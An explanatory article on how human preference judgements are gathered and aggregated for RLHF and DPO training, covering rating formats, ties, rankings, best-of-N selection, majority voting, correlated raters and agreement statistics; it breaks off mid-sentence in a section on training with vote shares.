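# Aggregating human preferences for training AI models: methods and rater effort

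## How human judgements become training data

Preference data are records of people's judgements about text that an AI model wrote. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train their models on these records so that they produce more of what people prefer. Raters often disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so a developer needs a method for combining many judgements into one training signal, and the choice affects the finished model.

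Developers need such data for the second of two stages in building a language model. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the result as a document generator that reproduces the biases of its source material. The second stage, post-training, turns the generator into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks its simplest form into four steps: people rank responses, the developer combines the rankings if several people judged the same responses, a second model learns to predict the result, and the developer trains the language model using the second model's scores.

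### One comparison, step by step

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sea salty?" and the model writes two responses. One is three sentences long and correct. The other is longer and more fluent but gets a fact wrong. The prompt and its two responses make up a comparison. A rater (many papers say annotator, labeler or crowdworker) reads both responses and picks the short one, and the developer stores her choice as a label that records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Developers like this format because it is easy for the rater. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, she may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two is better.

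If three more people judged the same pair, the developer has four labels and needs a rule for combining, or aggregating, them. Majority vote keeps only the most frequent choice. The developer can instead keep the split, so that three votes out of four become a target of 0.75. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares models trained on each kind of target.

The next step is to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. It is usually a language model with an extra output that yields one number, typically read at the last token (word or word fragment) of the response, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the rejected one. Only the gap between the scores affects the model's predictions, so adding ten points to both answers about the sea would change nothing.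 The usual formula for turning that gap into a probability of being chosen is the Bradley-Terry model, which has its own section below.

The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this step. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the training code subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's spread. If four responses score 1, 2, 2 and 7, the average is 3, so training reinforces the last response and discourages the others. Many pipelines also add a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes this penalty as a standard part of RLHF.

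The rater never sees these new responses. Her judgement affects how they are scored only through what the reward model inferred from her label, which didn't record the reason for her choice. She may have picked the short answer because it was correct or because it was short. If the other labels in the dataset don't separate those two explanations, the reward model may learn to reward brevity.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes it as converting the preferences directly into a supervised training objective. In effect, training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. DPO removes the last two of Coyne's four steps, but it uses the same labels, with most of the same problems.

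In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace learning from preferences to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated agents using people's choices between clips of behaviour, and according to the survey, researchers often cite this paper as the seminal work. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summarising text, and Ouyang and colleagues (2022) to following instructions in general.

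### The assumption behind the pipeline

Most of these pipelines rest on an assumption that *From Approximation to Emergence* states formally. Every response to a prompt has a true reward that nobody observes, and each comparison is a noisy measurement of the difference between two such rewards, more reliable when the difference is larger. Labels are therefore treated as noisy measurements of one stable preference. If this is right, the way to reduce the noise is to collect more labels.

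Careless raters can introduce errors into the training data. Random clicks do limited harm because they mostly cancel out, but skimming is worse because it produces systematic errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of raters who reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If most raters do this, ten thousand extra labels will only reinforce the mistake in the reward model.

A rater's judgements can also change during a session. After four hours, she may be tired or may have started to interpret the instructions differently, and she may label the sea comparison differently than she would have at the start. If so, her preference wasn't stable. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fatigue among the things that labels reflect, but doesn't measure its effect. Later sections cover what researchers have measured and tests of whether a label reflects a stable preference.

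Finally, two careful, well-rested raters can want different things from the same answer. There is then no single true reward to estimate, and an average of their judgements may match neither rater's preferences.

A label that goes against the majority might be a slip, a result of fatigue or an honest minority view, and all three look identical in the data. According to Coyne, whether a developer should count a minority view as error depends on the raters' role. Disagreement is mostly noise if raters are there to apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time for, but if they represent the public, it is part of what the developer is trying to measure.

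### Most comparisons get one label

It seems to be unusual for several raters to judge the same comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a public dataset in which four people judged each of 10,461 comparisons, but its training set keeps only one of the four labels, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed comparisons judged by at least two people (or two reward models standing in for people). One of its datasets had a single rater for most comparisons, so it could keep only a small subset of that dataset. Datasets with several labels per comparison are modest in size. The four used in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* range from roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons.

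This evidence is incomplete, and companies rarely publish how many labels they buy per comparison. But a budget of 10,000 labels covers 10,000 different comparisons at one label each, or 2,500 at four each, so a developer who wants the reward model to handle many kinds of prompt also has a reason to collect only one label per comparison.

When each comparison has only one label, judgements are aggregated when the reward model is fitted. Suppose a hundred raters each judge a different prompt with a short correct response and a long flawed one, and seventy pick the short response. If the reward model can't distinguish those seventy comparisons from the other thirty, the best fit is a score gap that predicts a 70 percent chance of the short response winning. The model then scores the short response higher in all hundred comparisons, including the thirty where the rater chose the long one.

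Some information is permanently lost at this point. The same 70 percent could mean that each of the hundred comparisons splits people 70 to 30, or that everyone would agree on the short response in seventy comparisons and on the long one in the other thirty. Several labels per comparison would distinguish these cases, but single labels can't unless some feature of the text reveals the difference. In a standard fit, every label also counts the same, so a rater who supplies a thousand labels has a thousand times the weight of a rater who supplies one. This weighting results from who was available to work, not from a deliberate choice.

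### Who the raters are

Many raters are paid workers whom developers reach through intermediaries. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company partners with "data work platforms" to engage people for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

Other projects pay for expertise. Each comparison in MultiPref has four labels, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from experts, whom *ResponseRank* defines as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. The pool had 227 people. For HelpSteer3, another public dataset, professional annotators also wrote a free-form rationale about the responses, so it has at least some record of why raters chose as they did.

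Raters, expert or not, may now have a good deal of machine help. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) required annotators to use a search engine for anything that needed fact-checking and to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. Annotators could also consult chatbots, but they could not hand over the whole decision. They were responsible for the final label, which Liu and colleagues count as human annotation. That seems fair, but it means that a "human label" can be partly a judgement about whether to trust another model.

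The users of a product are the cheapest raters. Some chatbots sometimes show two responses side by side and ask which is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) argues that users often know the subject of their own question better than a hired rater would, but some pay much less attention than others. The paper proposes estimating each user's attentiveness from their history of choices and training only on labels from attentive users. Developers also collect looser signals. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, states that the company may train on chats when a user presses a thumbs or feedback button or otherwise agrees to share them.

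OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions vendors, "experienced professionals" who created examples of knowledge work, and users of ChatGPT and Codex who have not opted out. It does not mention preference labels, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model was trained on comparisons.

### What human preference data is for now

Human comparisons have lost ground to two alternatives. One is the automatically checkable reward, where a program, rather than a rater, tests whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents. Some developers use only this kind of reward in their reinforcement learning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check every prompt in that model's reinforcement learning data,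 so the developers saw no reason to train a reward model whose noise might outweigh the signal.

The other alternative is AI feedback, in which a language model makes the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews results in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarization and dialogue at much lower cost. The same review adds that the AI judge's biases carry over into the trained model, so many systems keep some human supervision.

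Human judgement is needed mostly for work that no program can check. Yang and colleagues train their model mostly with checkable rewards, but they still include an RLHF stage for creative writing and for coding and mathematical problems without a verifiable answer. In one comparison, 160 steps of RLHF raised the model's creative writing score on the ArenaHard v2 benchmark from 40.6 to 71.2. A language model grades that benchmark, so the gain is indirect evidence about human taste. Yang and colleagues also put RLHF later in the sequence partly because training on checkable instructions, such as keeping an answer under 200 words, can make a model worse at what people like in conversation, and RLHF helps reverse this.

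*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that AI judges could take over here too. The researchers took complaints that users had made in real conversations and had a model revise its response with and without the complaint. A large model resolved 89 percent of the problems with the complaint and 70 percent without it. A strong AI judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one informed by the complaint had fixed the problem. For the large model's revisions, it preferred the fixed version only 34 percent of the time. That figure deserves some caution, because an AI model also decided which problems counted as fixed, and on the real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The gap between user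 feedback and the AI judge still looks real, because on errors that the researchers had planted, agreement was much better, at 0.81, and the judge picked the fixed version of the large model's revisions only 54.6 percent of the time.

Developers have tended to use a few human labels to guide a much larger number of machine labels. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million, far more than people could read. They tested the reward model against human-verified labels to find its mistakes. For each mistake, the system retrieved up to eight similar comparisons for AI judges to label, and gave those judges human-labelled examples to imitate. The last and largest round of filtering involved no people.

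Other projects then reuse the resulting reward models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, calls one of its stages RLHF but uses no new human labels in it. The stage takes prompts from an old human preference dataset, discards the raters' choices, and uses one of the reward models from Liu and colleagues for all the scoring. Any human judgement in that stage therefore comes second-hand or third-hand, through the reward model.

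*RightDiff* (2026) uses existing labels to filter AI judgements. A large language model writes a detailed judgement of each comparison, and the pipeline discards any judgement whose verdict contradicts the dataset's label. Some of those labels came from the HelpSteer3 annotators. If a tired annotator picked the wrong response, the pipeline discards the AI judgements that got the comparison right and keeps those that repeat the mistake for training.

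## What raters are asked: scores, choices and rankings

So far the rater has picked the better of two answers, but the developer could also ask her to score each answer, say how much better the winner is, or rank a whole batch. These formats require different work from the rater and record different information. They can also lead to different conclusions about which of two answers is better.

### Scores

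In the scoring format, the rater reads one response and gives it a number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. She has to remember what a 5 looks like and apply the same standard to every response. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this a great burden because she has no other response to compare it with. The developer gets a number for each response and can use these to estimate how much better one response is than another. But the scale can't record differences smaller than one step, so two responses can both get a 3 even if the rater would clearly prefer one of them.

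Scores also vary with the person giving them. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had four people score each of 1,000 responses from 1 to 7. On average, one rater's score was 1.08 points from the rounded average of the other three. Some of that gap comes from real disagreement about what makes a good response, and some comes from how people map quality to numbers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) note both differences between raters in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*.

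Suppose a generous rater scores three answers 7, 6 and 5, and a strict rater scores the same answers 4, 3 and 2. They agree on the order. But if the developer has only the strict rater's score for the best answer (4) and only the generous rater's score for the worst (5), the worst answer appears better than the best.

Per-rater normalization corrects this by subtracting each rater's average from her scores and dividing by her standard deviation, a measure of how widely her scores vary. Both raters' scores become 1, 0 and −1, and the best answer ranks first again. Normalization is only appropriate if the raters saw responses of similar quality. If the strict rater only seemed strict because she received a worse batch, normalization would erase a real difference in quality. It also requires enough scores from each rater to estimate her average, and it can't correct for a rater who becomes stricter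 or more lenient partway through the work.

### Choices

A rater who sees two responses side by side doesn't need a fixed standard, because she can judge each against the other. She has to read both and keep both in mind, which has drawbacks that a later section covers. The developer records only which response she picked. If she prefers the short answer about the sea, her label is the same whether the long one contains one wrong date or is complete nonsense.

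Kaufmann and colleagues report that choices are less subjective and more consistent than scores, but that each choice carries little information. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites a series of studies in which assessors of search results also agreed more often on choices than on graded scores. Part of this difference may arise because two people are more likely to match by luck with two options than with seven.

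### Do scores and choices agree?

Bansal and colleagues ran the first direct test of this for language models, using responses from the small model Alpaca-7B. Thirteen workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored responses one at a time. Thirteen other workers saw the same responses in 500 pairs and chose the better one or answered "equal". Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined three of their labels.

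To compare the formats, the researchers converted scores into choices. For example, a response that scored 5 beat one that scored 4, and two that both scored 5 tied. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, scored the responses and chose between them for about 42,000 pairs. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order.

| Result | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
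|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The formats gave different verdicts on nearly 60 percent of pairs, the figure Bansal and colleagues emphasize. Most of these disagreements come from ties. Outright reversals, where one format favours A and the other favours B, occurred in about one pair in seven for people and one in eleven for the AI rater.

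The human result is also weaker because different people did the two tasks, so some of the mismatch must be ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's choice matched the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side answered "equal", and got 62.7 percent. By the same rule, agreement between scores and choices was 63.1 percent, about as low as agreement between raters using the same format. The comparison is rough, because a combined verdict from three people should be steadier than one person's, and the format may well have its own effect. The AI result is better evidence for such an effect, since the same model did both tasks. GPT-4, a stronger model, still gave conflicting verdicts half the time.

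Conflicts were more common when the two responses were close in quality. In one example, raters choosing between the responses found the first dull and preferred the denser second one, while raters giving scores marked the second one down for being dense and not following the instructions. Seeing the responses together may change which qualities a rater notices. Bansal and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which raters saw both responses at once but scored each one. Those scores disagreed on 58 percent of pairs with the scores collected when raters saw one response at a time, which suggests that ratings depend on whether raters see the responses together as well as on whether they score or choose.

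The researchers then tested whether the format affects a finished system. They had too few human labels for training, so they trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Evaluators compared the selected response with one from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

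When people evaluated by choosing, a randomly picked Alpaca response had a win rate of 33.9 percent. The reward model trained on scores raised this to 39.2 percent and the one trained on choices to 45.1 percent. When people evaluated by scoring, the gains were 5 points for the model trained on scores and 4.3 points for the one trained on choices. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an evaluation favours the system trained in the same format. The results from evaluating by choices support this, but the 0.7-point gap from evaluating by scores could easily be chance with only 553 prompts. Still, a developer who evaluated by choices would decide that choices make much better training data, while one who evaluated by scores would see no clear difference.

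### What AI judges add

Most of the later work on this question uses AI judges instead of people, partly because of cost. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that repeating its consistency checks with human experts would take 100 days and cost about $82,000.

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether style could change an AI judge's verdict. For each pair of responses, they had another model rewrite the one the judge had ranked lower, making it sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The judge then switched to the rewritten response in about 35 percent of cases when it chose between the two, but in only 9 percent when it scored them separately.

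In another of their experiments, the judges compared a response that followed every formatting instruction with one that broke some of them. The judges generally identified the better response, whether by scoring or choosing, until the researchers made the worse one more assertive. Accuracy then fell sharply for choices, especially when the worse response had broken only one or two instructions, but stayed stable for scores. This counts against the possible explanation that scores are too coarse to register small changes of any kind, good or bad.

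*The Comparative Trap* (2024) also found that, on examples built to mislead them, AI evaluators were correct 36 percent of the time when choosing and 52 percent when scoring. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave paired responses average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. The models still picked winners when asked to choose, but on many questions the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison.

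Choices seem to exaggerate small differences, at least for AI judges. People may do the same, but these experiments didn't test them, so the 35 percent figure isn't an estimate for human raters.

### Ties and stated strength

A forced choice with no tie option doesn't let raters report that they have no preference. If a hundred raters see no difference between two responses and pick at random, the result is close to 50–50, but raters with strong and opposite views can produce the same split. With only one label per comparison, the developer doesn't see the split and can't tell a guess from a firm preference.

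Developers can offer "equal" as an answer, and according to Kaufmann and colleagues they commonly treat it as a fifty percent chance that each response is preferred. Some also offer "incomparable" and drop those comparisons from the data. Others leave out the tie option because they consider ties too rare to matter, but in the data from Bansal and colleagues, the combined human verdict was "equal" for 30.9 percent of pairs. When Bansal and colleagues trained on choices, they discarded the ties because their training method couldn't use pairs without a winner.

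AI judges may not use a tie option even when they should. Tripathi and colleagues gave them pairs of responses that followed the same instructions equally well and differed only in style. The judges declared a tie for 2 to 7 percent of the pairs, but when they scored each response separately, they gave both the same score for 85 to 93 percent of the pairs.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did not let raters declare a tie, because they wanted them to look harder at close cases. Three to five people judged each comparison. They first scored both responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and several other qualities, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could avoid choosing only by declaring both responses invalid.

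This gave the researchers scores and choices for the same pairs. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still showed a consistent preference 45.5 percent of the time, so the choices revealed differences that didn't show up on the five-point scale. Overall, the stated preferences correlated closely with the gap in scores (0.90, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). This looks very different from Bansal and colleagues' result, and this study's design probably explains much of the difference. The same people did both tasks in one sitting, with both responses in front of them, and could make their choices fit the scores they had just given.

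Ties also reappeared when Wang and colleagues combined the labels. They coded strength of preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), averaged the three most similar labels and rounded the result. If two raters slightly prefer the first response and one slightly prefers the second, the labels are −1, −1 and 1, and their average of −0.33 rounds to zero. A majority vote would have recorded a win for the first response. Wang and colleagues discarded the comparisons that rounded to zero, 22 percent of the samples, as too uncertain.

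Stated strength of preference has the same weakness as scores, because one rater's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". Agreement on the raw labels was moderate, at 0.49 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying labels and uncertain comparisons. Agreement rose because this filtering removed disagreement, so the higher figure reflects the consistency of the remaining data and not any improvement in the raters' reliability.

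Including the strength of raters' preferences in training improved the reward model. A model trained only on which response raters preferred scored 91.5 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two responses higher. When the training counted "much better" three times as heavily as "slightly better", the score rose to 92.7. A model trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0, so the format hardly mattered once the choices included strength. Training that model further on the choices raised the score to 93.7. These are small differences on one benchmark, but they suggest that much of the information missing from a plain choice is the size of the preference.

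### Rankings

A rater can also sort several responses from best to worst, which requires her to keep them all in mind or reread them. Kaufmann and colleagues say this provides more information but places a higher cognitive burden on the rater. Ranking can still save time overall, because she has to understand the prompt only once.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used rankings to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

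Those 36 pairs give much less information than 36 separate judgements would. If the rater puts A above B and B above C, then A above C follows. In a ranking of nine, the eight comparisons between neighbours fix the other 28. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, while 36 independent choices could come out in about 69 billion ways. A rater who misreads one response and puts it at the wrong end of the ranking can also get all eight of its pairs wrong.

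Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples and doing worse on new ones. Each response appeared in up to eight pairs, so the model was trained on it up to eight times in one pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging over them. A ranking of nine responses then counts as much as a ranking of four, even though it contains six times as many pairs.

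A ranking shows the order of responses but not how much better one is than the next. It also hides inconsistency, because someone who judges pairs separately can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no ranking can express. Tripathi and colleagues found such cycles in 8 to 11 percent of cases with two AI judges. When they had the judges rank three responses and then replaced the third with a different one, the order of the other two reversed in 7 to 17 percent of cases.

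### Picking the best of N

A rater can pick only the best of N responses instead of ranking them all, so she only has to remember her current favourite as she reads. The developer pairs her pick with a rejected response, either a random one from the same batch or the worst one, which she may have to identify separately. The developer doesn't learn how she would rank the remaining responses.

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out mathematically what a reward model learns from pairs like these. They assume that every response has a true quality and that the rater always finds the best one. Let F be the share of the language model's possible responses to a prompt that are no better than a given response. The chance that all N responses in a batch are no better than it is F^N. From this they derive which responses tend to win and what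 score the reward model learns for each.

The cleanest case is one where the rejected response comes from a fresh draw instead of the same batch. For two responses with shares F₁ and F₂, the gap between their learned scores is

N × ln(F₁ / F₂) + a remainder that stays bounded as N grows.

The order of the scores is correct, but the gaps between them reflect rank among the model's own responses. If one response is at the 90th percentile and another is at the 45th, the ratio of their percentiles is 2, and the logarithm of 2 is 0.69. The main term in the gap is N times this logarithm, which is 2.8 when N is 4 and 11.1 when N is 16, regardless of how much the responses differ in quality. If the model rarely writes anything between a poor answer and an excellent one, the two have similar percentiles and the learned gap is small.

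In practice, the rejected response comes from the same batch as the chosen one, so the chosen response is always the better of the two. Training can then widen the gap between their scores indefinitely unless something limits the scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, as N grows, the learned gaps approach those learned when the rejected response comes from outside the batch.

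A larger N widens the gaps and makes them easier to learn from a few examples. It also narrows the range of comparisons, because nearly all the winners are excellent and the reward model is trained on few comparisons between middling responses. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, choosing from two responses beat choosing from eight by up to 10 percent. With few pairs, choosing from larger batches did better.

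The researchers then tried real prompts and model-written responses, with the reward model from Liu and colleagues in place of human raters. 2,048 pairs from batches of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from batches of two. As the data grew, small batches came to match the accuracy of large ones but never exceeded it. Pukdee and colleagues recommend large batches when labels are scarce and small ones when labels are cheap.

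Whether that advice suits human raters depends on how much work it takes to find the best response. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one response. Pukdee and colleagues argue that it needs at most log₂ N comparisons, or four for a batch of 16, but that is the number of rounds. The 2,048 large batches would need 30,720 human comparisons, against 8,192 for the small ones, and raters would have twice as many responses to read. A large N might still be worthwhile where people can spot the best option at a glance, as with images. For long texts, asking for a larger number of plain choices looks like less work.

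## Majority voting

When several raters judge the same comparison, the simplest way to combine their labels is to keep the choice that most of them made. Each rater has one vote, regardless of how careful they are (a later section covers unequal votes). The standard argument for this rule dates from 1785 but depends on assumptions that often don't hold for preference data.

### Why a majority beats one rater

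Suppose the short answer about the sea really is better, and each rater has a 0.7 probability of picking it. Suppose also that raters err independently, so one rater's mistake doesn't change the odds for the next. Among three raters, the majority is right when all three are right, which has probability 0.7³ = 0.343, or when exactly one is wrong. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so this has probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The total is 0.784. For any odd number n of raters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

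Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n.

| One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Eleven raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.633 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 | over 0.999 |

Condorcet's jury theorem applies when voters are right independently and with the same probability p, where p is above one half. The majority's accuracy then rises with each larger odd-sized group and approaches certainty (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). It approaches certainty because the share of correct votes settles near p, which is more than half, as the number of voters grows.

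When p is below one half, as in the top row of the table, voting makes errors more likely. A rater who is right 40 percent of the time does better alone than in a group of five, because a group is more likely to choose the more common answer, which here is wrong. This can happen even with raters who are good on average, since they can still be mostly wrong about one kind of item. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports this pattern among people labelling data for AI. Voting generally reduced errors, but in the two blocks of items with the most lopsided mix of labels, error rates rose as the crowd grew.

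The theorem also applies only when a correct answer exists independently of the vote. There is one when raters judge which response gets the facts right, but there may not be when they say which response they prefer. In that case p can stand for the share of the population that prefers a response. If 70 percent of people prefer the short answer, a majority of three people picked at random will prefer it 78.4 percent of the time. The vote identifies the popular response more reliably than one rater would, but the 30 percent who prefer the other response haven't made a mistake.

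### Raters who make the same mistakes

Raters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same text under the same instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and lists shared evidence, shared concepts and a hot or noisy room as examples. If the long answer about the sea contains a plausible falsehood, all five raters may believe it.

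Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of votes. Record each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every two votes have correlation r, the variance grows to p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives by adding up the covariances. The number of independent votes with the same variance is therefore

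n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five votes with a correlation of r = 0.3 are equivalent to 5/2.2, or about 2.3, independent votes. Adding more raters never raises this effective number above 1/r, which is about 3.3 here.

A large correlated crowd can be more accurate than three independent raters. The formula only describes how much the vote share fluctuates, and the accuracy of the majority also depends on why the votes are correlated. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives an example where everyone casts the same vote with probability r and votes independently otherwise. With p = 0.7 and r = 0.3, the majority of five votes is right 79.6 percent of the time, and accuracy approaches 91 percent as the crowd grows.

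Suppose that one comparison in five contains a trap, such as a fluent falsehood, and that raters are right 20 percent of the time on traps and 82.5 percent of the time on everything else. Each rater is still right 70 percent of the time overall and the correlation is still about 0.3, but five votes are right only 77.9 percent of the time. Adding more raters can't raise accuracy above 80 percent, because the majority of a huge crowd is wrong on every trap. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the majority's error rate approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right as votes accumulate. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) reach a more realistic version of Condorcet's conclusion, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

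In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to three datasets in which 100 people had labelled each item. In two of them, people decided whether one sentence follows from another, and in the third they chose between two hypotheses. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. Labels from nine AI judges, drawn from seven model families, were worth only 2.2 to 2.5. On a set of response comparisons from RewardBench, the nine judges' labels were worth 2.0, and their majority vote was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for the best single judge.

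The human figures are probably too favorable. Kohli counted a label as wrong if it differed from the majority of the 100, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct. The ten labels were also drawn at random from each item's pool of answers, so they can't show whether particular raters tend to make mistakes on the same items.

Image labelling shows shared human error more directly. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024), a majority vote of independent annotators was more accurate than one annotator's work followed by two rounds of review. The reviewers tended to mark objects that weren't there. But the independent group missed just as many real objects, probably because low contrast or shadow hid the same ones from everybody.

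### What agreement measures

Developers rarely know p, since they have no answer key for most comparisons. What they can measure is how often two raters agree. Some of that agreement is luck, because two people clicking at random on an even two-way choice will match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who agree 73 percent of the time, when chance agreement would be 50 percent, have a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.46. Fleiss's kappa is a similar statistic for more than two raters.

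If every comparison has a right answer and raters err independently, the agreement rate also shows how accurate they are. Two raters with accuracy a agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability a² + (1 − a)². At 84 percent accuracy, they agree 73 percent of the time (0.706 + 0.026). The majority of three such raters would be right 93 percent of the time.

But raters would also agree 73 percent of the time if they always agreed on 46 percent of the comparisons and guessed on the other 54 percent, since their guesses would match half the time and add 27 points. A majority vote would then be random on more than half of the dataset. Shared mistakes make the agreement rate even harder to interpret, because two raters who believe the same false claim count as agreeing.

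Kappa can also fall sharply when nearly all items get the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.5 percent of 200 checks of paired materials and had a kappa of 0.000. This happens if one annotator gives all 200 items the same label and the other gives it to 199, because the agreement expected by chance is then also 99.5 percent. Comparisons avoid the problem if the developer randomizes which response appears first, because the two labels then occur about equally often.

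Low agreement isn't always a bad sign. If raters stand in for the public, one of the roles Coyne distinguishes, they should disagree as much as the public does.

### Agreement in real preference data

Recent preference datasets show moderate agreement. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters each chose one of four possible answers for every sample. All three agreed on 39.2 percent of samples, two agreed on 52.5 percent, and all three differed on the remaining 8.3 percent, leaving no majority. Two raters picked at random would therefore agree about 57 percent of the time. *SocialArena* calls this a high level of consistency because random guessing would produce unanimity in only 6.25 percent of samples, but doing better than chance is a low standard.

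In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts with at least a master's degree judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4 percent of the time, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.43, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. Kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, so many of the choices must have been close.

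The paper treats 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound for any model trained on these labels, but the limit is that low only in the worst case. The labels are majority votes, which can be more reliable than the individual raters. If the experts err independently and equally often on every pair, 71.4 percent agreement implies that each is right about 83 percent of the time and their majority about 92 percent, so a perfect model would match about 92 percent of the labels. The limit falls to 71.4 percent only if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which the experts are effectively choosing at random. The researchers' best model matched 65.7 percent of the labels, so it could have between about 6 and 26 percentage points left to gain.

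In *TaP* (2025), agreement among people was nearly 80 percent on a sample of 300 prompts, though this figure excludes some samples. AI judges agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time. This higher figure is weak evidence that AI judges are more accurate, because their errors overlap strongly in Kohli's data.

### What the vote discards

Majority voting assigns a comparison the same label whether five raters split 3 to 2 or all agreed. A reward model trained only on these labels cannot learn how many raters agreed.

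Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, point out that majority voting always discards the labels of raters with the less popular opinion, so the discarded labels aren't a random sample. They can make up a third of the labels with three raters and close to half with more. If the goal is to estimate the average opinion, majority voting moves the estimate away from it.

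Majority voting can also enlarge a bias. Suppose that 60 percent of raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal responses. The longer response then wins 60 percent of the time with single labels, 68 percent with a majority vote of five, and 75 percent with a vote of eleven. Voting strengthens the majority's choice whether it comes from a bias towards length or a real preference for thorough answers.

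### Training on vote shares

If the developer keeps the split as the target, such as 0.6 for a 3–2 vote, training minimizes

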